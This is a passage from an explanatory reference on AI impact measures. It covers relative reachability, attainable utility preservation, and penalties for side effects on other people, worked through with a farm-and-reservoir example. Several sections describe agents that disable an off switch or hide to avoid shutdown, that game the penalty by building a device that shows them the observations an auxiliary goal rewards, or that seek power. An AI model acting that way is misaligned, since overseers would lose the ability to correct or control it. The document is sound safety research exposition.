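Both methods give every state the same weight by default. In the reservoir that never refills, the first and last units the agent pumps each add 1/13 to the penalty, though the town might need the last unit much more than the first. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that people value some states much more than others, and suggested giving each state a weight that the agent could learn from human feedback. In 2020 they suggested learning the distribution of future tasks in the same way.

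Equal weights also affect how the methods count the opportunity cost of a limited resource. A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues asked whether an agent would ever use eggs for breakfast if it might need them for a cake later, and worried that fear of missing out would keep it from doing anything. The agent can still use the eggs, because the future-task reward does not forbid this and the rule for choosing $\beta$ requires that the agent can still do its task. But the method does count the lost cake against using the eggs, along with the custard, the meringue and every other lost use, whereas the opportunity cost of the eggs is the value of the best use alone. Because the method averages over all the uses, a resource with a hundred trivial uses can look more valuable than one with a single vital use.

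Another reviewer had the opposite worry, that some side effects would not affect any future task on the list. For a robot in a museum, the list would need a task for each statue. The exact method avoids this problem by treating every state as a possible goal, including the starting state with all the statues intact. The approximate method is more vulnerable to it, because its network learned from random samples of ten goals, drawn from a store of 100 states the agent had already encountered.

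Weights again raise the question of whose values they express. Krakovna told AXRP that a useful impact measure probably can't be independent of what people want, a point she credited to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. She gave Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which people might mind only if the water was special in some way. Lindner and colleagues objected similarly in 2021 that someone still has to specify the future tasks, and they considered the choice of values an open problem. Krakovna thought a separate impact term might still be worth having, even if the agent learns it from people, because it would make the agent's reward easier to interpret. She was unsure whether learning this term would be any easier than learning people's values in general.

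### The description of states

Deciding what counts as the same state is also difficult. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that if returning to a state meant putting every air molecule back in its place, no agent could do it, and the measure would record huge losses for any action. Krakovna replied that the description of a state should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. If people prefer green vases to red ones, the description has to include colour, but it can leave out the molecules. She hoped that a household robot would learn suitable features from the tasks people gave it, though she had not tried to build this.

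In an appendix to the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues offer a partial remedy: they measure how close the agent can get to a state, rather than whether it can reach it exactly, and score a distance of $\delta$ as $e^{-\delta}$. Suppose that after the agent's pumping the reservoir can refill to 11 units but never again to its full 12. The exact measure treats the full reservoir as completely lost. The distance-based measure gives a score of 0.37 if each missing unit counts as a distance of 1, and 0.90 if it counts as 0.1. The designer still has to choose this scale, which determines how much the missing unit matters.

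The state description also affects whether the agent is penalized for occupying a resource. If a state includes the water level but not the date, a reservoir that is full again in September makes up for one that was empty in August, apart from the discount for delay. If it also includes the date, "full on 10 August" is a separate state, and an agent that drains the reservoir until September can never reach it. The measure then counts the temporary loss as permanent, even without discounting. This partly protects the town, but it greatly increases the number of states. Thirteen water levels on each of 90 days make 1,170 states, and the 2018 method computes reachability for every pair of them, about 1.4 million pairs. Krakovna and colleagues proposed using a set of representative states instead, which on the farm would mean deciding which dates to leave out.

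## How does attainable utility preservation count lost options?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how well an agent could still achieve other goals, whereas relative reachability counts the states the agent can still reach. Turner proposed AUP in his 2018 post, where he named opportunity cost as one of two things that make an action impactful.

### Shrinking and enlarging what an agent can attain

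In Turner's account, every action commits the agent to some of the possible outcomes. Compared with doing nothing, an action can leave the agent able to attain fewer outcomes, which Turner calls an opportunity cost. An action can also leave it able to attain more, as earning money or getting a faster computer would. Being able to attain more outcomes helps with so many goals that AI safety researchers expect agents with little else in common to try for it, a pattern they call instrumental convergence.

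His simplest example has four points in a row: A, B, C and D. An agent at C can move one point per turn and earns a reward at B. If it moves to B, it can't reach D on the next turn. It has lost that option for now, even though nothing has broken and it can walk back.

Turner defined impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. By this definition, turning the planet into paperclips has an enormous impact because it leaves no metal or energy for other purposes, while making one paperclip has little impact because it uses almost none of the world's supply.

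Turner's measure covers what the agent could achieve for each of many goals, whereas an economist would count only the best alternative use of a resource and value it by what people want. Turner used the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's because he thought measuring what people could achieve would be too complicated.

He also argued that any action that changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal also changes how well it could achieve at least one other goal, so the measure registers every useful action. A commenter found the proof unclear but pointed out that such a goal is easy to construct by hand. However, the result covers every goal a computer could represent, and a working agent can check only a few.

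### The formula

In 2019, Turner and colleagues gave a simpler version of the measure. The designer supplies $n$ auxiliary goals, each with its own Q-values $Q_i$, and the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

where $\varnothing$ is the no-op. Because Q-values assume that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, each term compares the best plans for one auxiliary goal, which is closer to opportunity cost than an average over every possible use.

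The units of the auxiliary goals are arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would multiply the penalty by ten without changing anything in the world. To cancel this, Turner and colleagues divide by a scaling term, for which they normally use everything the agent could achieve for the auxiliary goals after a no-op:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

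$R$ is the reward for the agent's own task. The auxiliary rewards must be positive for this scaling to work.

The agent can learn the auxiliary Q-values by trial and error, alongside the Q-values for its own reward, and Turner and colleagues prove that the learning converges. With 30 auxiliary goals, it learns 30 extra sets of Q-values, whereas relative reachability needs a number for every pair of states. They also show that relative reachability is a special case of AUP in which each auxiliary goal is to be in one particular state and only losses count.

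### A reservoir with three auxiliary goals

In a one-step example made up for this reference, a farm agent gets a reward of 10 for irrigating with reservoir water, 8 for irrigating with recycled water and 0 for doing nothing. The designer has chosen three auxiliary goals: keeping the town's tanks full, washing the farm machinery and keeping the barn dry. Washing the machinery uses the same filters as recycling, so recycling makes that goal slightly harder. The example leaves out the scaling term.

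| Action | Reward | Town's tanks | Machinery | Barn | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Draw on the reservoir | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recycle water | 8 | 6 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The three middle columns are auxiliary Q-values. After the penalty, drawing on the reservoir is worth $10 - 5\lambda$ and recycling is worth $8 - 0.5\lambda$. The agent draws on the reservoir if $\lambda$ is below about 0.44, recycles if it is between 0.44 and 16, and does nothing if it is above 16. With the scaling term, which is 16 here, the thresholds would be about 7.1 and 256.

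Without the first auxiliary goal, drawing on the reservoir no longer changes any auxiliary Q-value, so its penalty falls to 0, while the penalty for recycling stays at 0.5. The agent then prefers the reservoir at every value of $\lambda$, and raising $\lambda$ only lowers recycling's score. The opportunity cost to the town is unchanged, but AUP counts it only if at least one auxiliary goal depends on the water.

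### Why gains count too

AUP penalizes gains as heavily as losses, whereas relative reachability does not penalize gains. Penalizing gains seems odd at first, because people would usually be glad if an agent became better at doing what they really want.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because people must also be able to correct the agent. Suppose someone is about to switch it off. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, so hiding raises all its auxiliary Q-values. A penalty on losses alone would be zero for hiding, and the agent would have no reason to accept the shutdown. Penalizing any change gives hiding a large penalty.

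To see the drawback, suppose the farm agent has a fourth option, digging a second well, which earns 9 and raises the Q-value for the town's tanks from 6 to 11. The penalty is 5, the same as for draining the reservoir. Draining earns 10, so the agent prefers it to digging the well at every value of $\lambda$, even though the well helps the town and draining harms it. If only losses counted, the well would have no penalty and the agent would dig it for any $\lambda$ above 0.2.

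A commenter on Turner's post raised a related problem with shutdown. A switch that stops the agent may reflect a supervisor's decision, which the agent should respect, or it may be an ordinary obstacle, which the agent should remove. AUP penalizes the agent equally for disabling either one, because telling them apart would require knowing who or what put the switch there.

AUP's penalty adds the loss of other uses to the growth of the agent's power, though an economist wouldn't count a gain in ability as an opportunity cost. It is therefore impossible to tell from a single penalty which of the two it reflects.

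### The 2019 gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds. Three of these resemble the Box, Vase and Sushi environments.

- In Options, a crate stands in the way, and the agent should not push it into a corner for good.
- In Damage, a person paces back and forth, and the agent should not bump into them.
- In Correction, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off switch, which it should leave alone.
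- In Offset, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and should not put it back.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not block it.

The agent earned 1 for its task. The experimenters subtracted 2 from its score for the side effect, but the agent never observed this deduction. By default, $\lambda$ was 0.67 and there were 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned every state a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

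| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
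| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The standard version uses the stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts. The version without rollouts learned by trial and error and looked only one step ahead, which is why it failed Correction. If the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so it seems to lose very little by waiting. Turner and colleagues calculate the penalty for a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. The one-step penalty for disabling the switch is 1, but a comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

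These results reflect the baseline and the treatment of gains more than the choice between goals and states. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the same baseline and penalized gains. The planning agents also had perfect models of their worlds, which a farm agent wouldn't have.

More surprisingly, Turner and colleagues found that random goals worked at all, and that five were enough. If Q-values for different goals were unrelated, a designer would need a vast number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects."

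### SafeLife, 2020

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried the method on a larger scale in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come to life or die depending on their neighbours. Its levels have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds, and a small disturbance can spread.

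The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Green cell patterns represented what people want left alone, and the agent's reward did not depend on them. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 to this score.

Random rewards for individual states would have taken far too long to learn here. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network called an autoencoder learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for that reward, then trained on its task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps.

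Turner and colleagues compared this agent with four others. Two used standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, without a penalty. Another replaced the autoencoder with a random formula applied to the image, and the last one, called Naive, paid a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. The table compares AUP with PPO, the algorithm on which it was built:

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
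|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green patterns | Higher than PPO | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | Lower than PPO | 63% |
| Create grey cells, with new cells appearing at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

Naive, which penalizes all change, caused fewer side effects than AUP when removing red cells and when creating grey cells among more green patterns, though it earned less reward. Only the agent changes the green cells in those tasks, so Naive's penalty closely tracks the side-effect score. When new cells appeared at random, Naive wandered about and usually earned nothing. AUP's advantage was that it could still do its task when the environment changed on its own.

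Its success depended on the details. The random formula reduced side effects by 48% in the last task but did little or nothing when the agent had to remove red cells. More auxiliary goals made things worse, as a separate set of runs on the first task showed:

| Auxiliary goals | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 29.6 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 3.77 |
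| 8 | 0.2 | 1.27 |

With eight auxiliary goals, the agent achieved almost nothing. This surprised Turner and colleagues, because adding goals in the gridworlds had helped without hurting the task. However, the runs may not have tested a variety of goals. When the autoencoder outputs one number, the procedure they describe seems to make every auxiliary goal the same, though the agent learns separate Q-values for each.

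The agents in the main comparison were also tested on the levels they had trained on. When every episode took place in a new level, the best-balanced AUP setting earned about as much reward as PPO and lowered the side-effect score by about a fifth, from 5.04 to 3.95. With eight fixed levels, the score fell by about half.

Turner and colleagues suspected that one goal was enough because destroying patterns makes most goals harder, so it is likely to affect any one goal. They also suggested that the penalty may have helped the agent learn its task, since AUP learned faster than PPO once the penalty began. This would explain why AUP generally earned about as much reward as PPO. If so, part of AUP's good reward in SafeLife is unrelated to preserving options.

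### An objective that arrives late

The experiments did not show what problem an agent solves when it preserves its options. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) proposed an answer in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. In their model, the agent starts work without knowing the true objective, and a person reveals it later. Similarly, an idle taxi driver doesn't know who the next customer will be, and so benefits from waiting near many likely customers.

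Suppose the person reveals the objective at step $t$. Until then the agent must act the same way whatever the objective turns out to be, so its expected reward at each step is the average over the possible objectives, $\bar R$. Afterwards it can do as well as possible for the true one. Its expected total is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i\, \bar R(s_i) \;+\; \gamma^t\, \bar V(s_t)\right]$$

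where $\bar V(s_t)$ is the average, over the possible objectives, of the best total the agent could still achieve from its state at that time. Theorem 2.7 is this result in a slightly different form. Its second part uses a rescaled version of $\bar V$ that leaves out the current step's reward, which Turner and colleagues call POWER. The best agent trades average reward now against its ability to pursue a range of objectives later.

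In an invented example, a farm agent can lay permanent channels that send all its water to the wheat, which is worth 5 a season on average over the owner's possible objectives. Or it can keep the water available for any use, which is worth 3 a season until the owner decides on an objective. The channels earn 5 a season whatever he decides, for a total of 50 at a discount factor of 0.9. Without them, the agent can expect a total of 60 from the time he decides. If he decides after $t$ seasons, keeping the water available is therefore worth $30 + 30 \times 0.9^t$, which is 57 for one season and 49.7 for four. The agent should keep the water available if the owner will decide within three seasons, and lay the channels if he will take longer.

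This comes close to an expected opportunity cost. For each possible objective, the agent counts only the best use it could still make of the water, and it weights each objective by its probability.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and the true reward depends only on the state.
- The agent knows how likely each possible objective is.
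- The person reveals the whole objective at once and does nothing else that affects the world.
- The time of the announcement doesn't depend on anything the agent does.
- Once it knows the objective, the agent pursues it perfectly.

The second assumption brings back the problem of the unlisted resource. If none of the possible objectives involves the town's water, the agent has no reason to save it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about the objective is hard to specify. They suggest viewing existing penalties as ways to get reasonable behavior from the agent without specifying that uncertainty exactly.

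An agent that wants to keep its options open might prevent people from correcting it. The model's assumption about timing leaves out this danger, because nothing the agent does can affect the announcement. This also explains why every gain in ability counts as good in the theorem, while AUP penalizes gains, partly to keep the agent correctable. Turner and colleagues say they did not derive AUP or any other existing method as a solution to their model.

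They did find a close resemblance. If an announcement has a fixed probability at each step, the best behaviour also maximizes an ordinary reward minus a penalty for falling below what a baseline policy could achieve. The penalty's weight rises with that probability. The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues is approximately the special case in which each possible objective is to reach one particular state.

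Turner and colleagues also used the model to score agents. They ran an AUP agent and an agent with no penalty in the Options and Damage gridworlds, revealed a new objective at step 10, and added up what each agent had earned before then and could earn afterwards. Across 1,000 random objectives, the AUP agent did better on 78% in Options and 49% in Damage. Its average advantage was 15.59 in Options and 1.22 in Damage. They didn't know why the results in Damage were different.

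AUP scored 472 and 495 points higher in the two worlds when the true objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, and only 2 and 20 points lower when the true objective was the exact opposite. So the agent kept the ability to do what its designers wanted while losing little of its ability to do the reverse.

### Are random goals enough?

The usual explanation for why random goals work is that most goals draw on the same resources, so an agent that uses one up makes most goals harder to achieve. In 2019 Turner had only an intuition for this. He told AXRP in 2021 that he had "no idea" at the time how to explain it formally. He could point to cases such as death, which prevents an agent from achieving any of its goals, and extra speed, which helps with nearly all of them.

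He then worked with others on a theory of why agents tend to seek power. Roughly, if one option leads to more possible outcomes than another, it is the better choice for most goals. There are exceptions. An agent that can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot has little reason to spend time removing that limit, because most goals don't involve that spot.

Random goals can improve on relative reachability by penalizing the loss of an option more when fewer options remain. In the example of the reservoir that never refills, the water level can be any whole number from 0 to 12. Suppose that each auxiliary goal gives every level a random reward between 0 and 1, and that the agent has plenty of time to pump down to the level with the highest reward and stay there. With $m$ levels within reach, the best reward is $m/(m+1)$ on average. Pumping the first unit lowers this from 0.929 to 0.923,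 while pumping the last lowers it from 0.667 to 0.5. The penalty for the last unit is therefore about 30 times the penalty for the first, whereas relative reachability penalizes both equally. This is closer to how the town would value the water, but the penalty depends only on the number of reachable levels, so it would be the same if there were no town.

The explanation is weaker for a resource with a specialised use. Suppose only one random goal in a hundred depends on clean drinking water. A set of five goals has about a 5% chance of including one that does, and a set of 30 has about a 26% chance. Adding more goals doesn't solve this, because AUP divides the penalty by a total over all of them. With a very large set, the penalty would almost certainly include the loss, but at about a hundredth of the weight it would have if every goal needed the water.

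AUP with random goals measures how many goals a resource serves, while opportunity cost depends on the value of its best alternative use. The two agree fairly well for money, electricity or the agent's own continued operation, which help with nearly every goal. They can differ greatly for a town's drinking water or a rare medicine. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because none of them varied how many goals depended on the thing at risk.

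### Objections and Turner's later view

Krakovna doubted that random goals would carry over to the real world. Most of what changes there, such as heat and the positions of air molecules, doesn't matter to people, and she expected random goals to depend mainly on these details. She thought a designer might still choose goals that broadly sample what people care about, and that this might be easier than learning people's values in full.

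Turner replied that AUP measures how well the agent could bring about whatever observations a goal rewards, not the state of the world. He expected power to help with this even when the goals are absurd. In his example, an agent chooses between permanently painting part of a wall yellow and ravaging the surroundings in a way that would remain possible later. A measure of reachable states can rate the paint as worse, because the unpainted states are gone. But the agent's ability to achieve goals that reward certain colours in its field of view hardly changes, because it can look at another part of the room. Another participant in the discussion thought that a measure of reachable states could get much the same benefit by describing states more coarsely.

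By 2021 Turner had accepted part of the objection. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised the same problem about molecules, Turner said that auxiliary goals should have the same format as the agent's main reward, which usually refers to objects rather than particles. On the farm this would probably mean goals about crops, money and machines. These goals might still omit the town's water, because the main reward omits it too.

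Other commenters doubted that the agent would be both safe and useful. One argued that it is hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let the agent do something worthwhile. Another expected that a penalty strong enough to stop catastrophes would also block most interesting plans. Turner responded in 2018 by proposing to start with a tiny impact budget and raise it gradually until the agent became useful. He conceded that people might be tempted to raise it too far.

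An agent might also get around the penalty, for example by building a device that shows it whatever observations an auxiliary goal rewards. Its attainable values would then stay the same while it pursued its main goal without limit. Turner proposed penalizing any action that doesn't help with the main goal, which would include building such a device. He presented this idea as promising but did not prove that it would work.

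He later told AXRP that impact measures could still help with practical problems, such as keeping a robot from breaking things, but that he was less hopeful about using them to make very advanced AI safe. Even if designers could set a safe limit on impact, competing firms would face pressure to raise it. An impact measure also doesn't help ensure that training produces an agent that pursues the intended goal. With very advanced AI, he worried more about an agent taking power from people than about broken vases, and he saw some promise in penalizing an agent for becoming much better at achieving its own main goal. That penalty would focus more on gains in power than on opportunity costs.

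In 2022 Turner and colleagues added a more basic reservation, that it can be misleading to treat a reward function as a description of what the agent wants, as their formulas do. Reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the trained agent need not value the reward itself. Designers therefore need more than a formula that balances a task against lost options if they want to produce an agent that cares about that balance. Turner and colleagues considered learning how to do this the top technical challenge in AI alignment, and called their paper a very small contribution.

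## Do the penalties protect other people's use of a resource?

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent itself could still do, so they can miss losses to other people. On the farm, the water the agent uses would otherwise go mostly to the town, and the town can lose its use of the reservoir while the agent can still draw from it.

### A gate with one key

Suppose that anyone can walk up to the reservoir's pump and draw water. The agent fences off the pump to keep cattle away from it, locks the gate and keeps the only key. The agent can unlock the gate in one step, so, as with the shared pump earlier, it loses only 0.01 of reachability at a discount factor of 0.99. The town can no longer draw water at all, and the same calculation for the town would give a loss of 1. The table compares this with two other things the agent could do with the key:

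| What the agent does with the key | Agent's loss | Town's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 0.01 | 1 |
| Gives it to the town, which shuts the agent out | 1 | 0.01 |
| Drops it in the reservoir | 1 | 1 |

A penalty on the agent's lost options is 100 times as large when the agent gives the town the key as when it keeps the key, even though the town has no water without the key.

An auxiliary goal about the town doesn't solve this, because the Q-value for keeping the town's tanks full measures how well the agent could fill them. If the agent locks the townspeople out but has the key, it could still unlock the gate and fill the tanks itself, so the Q-value hardly changes.

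*Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) criticized several earlier methods because they reward an agent for preserving its own abilities, and argued that designers need to consider effects on others explicitly. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gave the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still use it but shorter agents may not be able to. A robot that keeps the household's only screwdriver after finishing its job causes a similar problem.

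### When the agent's options track other people's

Turner uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's abilities, which works when the agent destroys something or uses it up. If the agent drains the reservoir for good, neither the agent nor the town can draw from it, and the designer doesn't need to know that the town exists.

The protection fails when the agent controls access to the water, as with the gate, and when the agent's needs differ from people's. If fertiliser runs off the wheat into the reservoir, the agent can irrigate as well as before, but the town can't drink the water. The agent may also have a substitute that the town lacks, such as a private well.

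AUP addresses part of the problem because it penalizes gains as well as losses. If the town would have drawn the reservoir down over the summer, locking the gate leaves more water for the agent. The agent's Q-values for any goal that needs water then rise, so AUP penalizes locking the gate. But this works only if the agent's predictions include the town's pumping. The size of the penalty also depends on what the agent could do with the extra water, not on what the town needed it for. Relative reachability ignores gains, so it would miss this effect.

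### Counting the goals that others can no longer reach

Klassen and colleagues measured other agents' options directly. They worked in symbolic planning, where a state is a list of facts that are true, such as "the gate is locked", and each action adds or deletes facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. They assumed that the acting agent completes its plan before another agent starts from the resulting state.

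They defined three kinds of side effect:

- A fluent side effect is a change in a fact that the goal didn't ask for. ("Fluent" is the planning term for a fact that can change.)
- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have reached some goal from the starting state but can't reach it after the plan.
- A policy side effect occurs when another agent can no longer reach a goal by following a particular policy, even if it could still get there some other way.

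To compare plans, the designer lists pairs of a goal $G$ and an agent $i$ that might pursue it, and gives each pair a weight $w$. The score of a plan $\pi$ is the total weight of the goals it blocks:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{(G,\,i)} w(G,i)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,i \text{ cannot reach } G \text{ after } \pi\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. If each weight is the probability that a particular agent comes next with a particular goal, the plan with the lowest score is the least likely to block whoever comes next. A designer who wants to protect people's freedom to choose could instead weight the goals by importance, including goals that nobody is likely to pursue.

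In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. The oil doesn't stop the truck, but animals can't cross it. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean at most three squares, and cleaning the right ones leaves only one goal blocked. The raccoon can then reach the fountain, but not by the path it had planned, so the truck's plan still has two policy side effects.

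Klassen and colleagues find such plans by rewriting the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve it. Once the truck has reached the factory, the planner saves a copy of the state and looks for a route the beaver could take to the tree. If it finds one, it marks that goal as done at no cost. Otherwise it can skip the goal at a cost equal to the goal's weight. It then restores the saved state and repeats this for each remaining pair of agent and goal. A plan is complete only once it has covered every pair, so the lowest-cost complete plan begins with the truck's least obstructive route.

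Klassen and colleagues tested this on 12 problems. Ordinary planning blocked other agents' goals in five of them, though three of the five were versions of one problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. Planning to preserve other agents' goals left one goal blocked in total, in the truck example. Planning to change as few facts as possible was less reliable. In the truck example it cut unrequested changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three of the animals' goals. In a floor-painting problem it cut them from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. These results support measuring effects on others instead of the amount of change, although the problems are small and the researchers chose domains in which agents could easily get in each other's way.

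The rewritten problem penalizes only blocked goals, so the truck would take a detour of any length to keep one more goal reachable. Klassen and colleagues left the cost of the agent's own actions to future work. The truck must also achieve its own goal, whatever the side effects. If the owner's goal were a harvest that needed all the water, every successful plan would empty the reservoir and the score would have no effect on the town's supply. A goal also counts as either reachable or not, so a plan that leaves the town with barely enough water to meet its goal scores the same as one that leaves plenty.

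Planning also took at least ten times as long, rising from 0.5 to 38 seconds in the truck example. A more basic difficulty is that someone has to list the other agents and their goals, much as they would otherwise have to list the resources to protect. Klassen and colleagues warned that an agent protecting the listed goals could disrupt unlisted ones. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022), they acknowledged that they had written the goals by hand and suggested that a system could learn them from data.

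### Giving the agent a stake in what others achieve

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, used reinforcement learning, which can register partial losses. Their agent receives its ordinary reward $r_1$ multiplied by a "caring coefficient" $\alpha_1$. When it reaches a final state $s'$, it also receives

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Each $V$ is a value function, which gives the total reward somebody else could expect starting from that state. $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is the right one, and $\alpha_2$ sets how much weight the agent gives to others' expected reward.

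In the original reservoir example, each unit left over is worth 6 to the town, so with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and no discounting, the agent in effect incurs a penalty of $6\alpha_2$ for each unit it pumps. If $\alpha_2$ is 1, it pumps the best amount, four units. If $\alpha_2$ is 2, it pumps nothing, which is too cautious. Now suppose the town can use only five units. At $\alpha_2 = 1$, the agent pumps seven of the 12 and stops, because taking those seven still leaves the town all the water it can use.

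Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested a version of the locked gate. In their gridworld, agents need the only key to a factory to make boxes there. When the first agent considered only its own reward, it finished its box and left with the key. With a small positive $\alpha_2$, it returned the key before leaving. With a larger one, it also brought extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the next agent. The two agents' total reward was highest at a middle value of $\alpha_2$, because at high values the first agent gave up at least as much reward as the second gained.

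In a variant of this world, both agents were present at once, and the first received a share of the second's reward as it came in. The second agent followed a fixed policy. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the results were:

| Caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ | First agent | Second agent | Total | Behaviour of the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
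| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Returns the key as it leaves |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the other agent use the key first |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so returning it is worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. Almost any concern for others meets that threshold. The choice of coefficient matters more in the reservoir example, because the water is valuable to both sides and the agent's behaviour changes gradually with the coefficient.

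Designers using this method need to know what other people's value functions might be. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggested estimating them by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but didn't attempt this. They also found that an agent might avoid ever finishing, because it is penalized for the state it leaves behind only when it stops. They proved that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step of the task has a negative reward and at least one policy always finishes.

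Members of the same group later studied side effects on what people know. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extended an existing method to avoid some of these effects in certain cases. On the farm, such an effect might occur if the agent moved the town's depth gauge while repairing the dam, and the town then planned its summer around a wrong reading.

### Weighing people against one another

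When an agent's actions affect several people, the designer has to decide how much each of them counts. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues showed the effect of this choice with a garden that lies on the shortest path to an exit. Its owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. An agent that gives the owner no weight walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, the agent walks round it but doesn't spend 50 on a fence, because that is more than the damage the fence would prevent. With a weight of 10, the agent builds the fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way round as well.

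They also compared ways of combining people's interests. In their example, several agents want to play with a doll, and the acting agent decides where to leave it. If it maximises the average of the others' expected rewards, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it maximises the lowest expected reward, it moves the doll nearer to whoever is furthest away. A third rule penalises making anyone worse off than at the start and gives no credit for improvements, so the agent leaves the doll where it found it. None of these rules is a neutral default. For the reservoir, the third would protect everyone's existing access, including that of a farm that had been taking too much.

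Even a simple sum requires a common scale. If the town's reward function used numbers ten times as large, the town would have ten times the influence on the agent, although nobody's needs had changed. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues called this a classic philosophical problem and noted that adjusting the coefficients may not solve it, because the right values are hard to determine. Choosing the worst-off person has the same problem, because deciding who is worst off also requires a common scale.

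Adding value functions can also overstate the opportunity cost. Suppose a litre of water is worth 6 to the town and 8 to a village, and each value function assumes that nobody else will take it. The sum is 14, but only one of them can have the litre, so the opportunity cost is 8. Averaging with equal probabilities gives 7. To get the right answer, the agent would need to predict how the town and the village would share the water.

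### Serving the owner and serving society

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguished two aims that people often both call "alignment". An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effect on others. It has social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

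They illustrate the difference with a man whose recommendation system, built to maximise engagement on a social network, increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because his objective left out something he cared about. If he finds out and carries on, social alignment has failed. By the same reasoning, the farm agent that pumps ten units fails its owner if he cares about the town. If he doesn't, the agent is doing what he wants, and understanding his wishes better would not help the town.

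This matters for impact penalties because the owner normally chooses the penalty weight. He gets the wheat and the town bears the loss, so he has little reason to set it high. Measuring the town's options instead of the agent's doesn't change his incentive. Korinek and Balwit therefore thought that social alignment would generally require outside intervention through law, social norms and other forms of governance.

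They asked only that people weigh the costs of an externality against its benefits, not that they eliminate every externality. A company that improves its product takes customers from a competitor, and society usually accepts this. An agent that had to preserve everyone's options could hardly buy the last bag of seed in a shop, because other customers could then no longer buy it.

Society also may not agree on the right balance. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's result that there is generally no way, short of dictatorship, to combine individual preferences into a complete and consistent social ranking. They suggest that AI systems should at least follow the rankings that people broadly agree on. On the farm, nearly everyone might agree that drinking water comes before a slightly larger harvest but disagree about how to share the rest. The agreed priority would then work much like a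 right to a minimum supply.

### Language-model agents and absent teams

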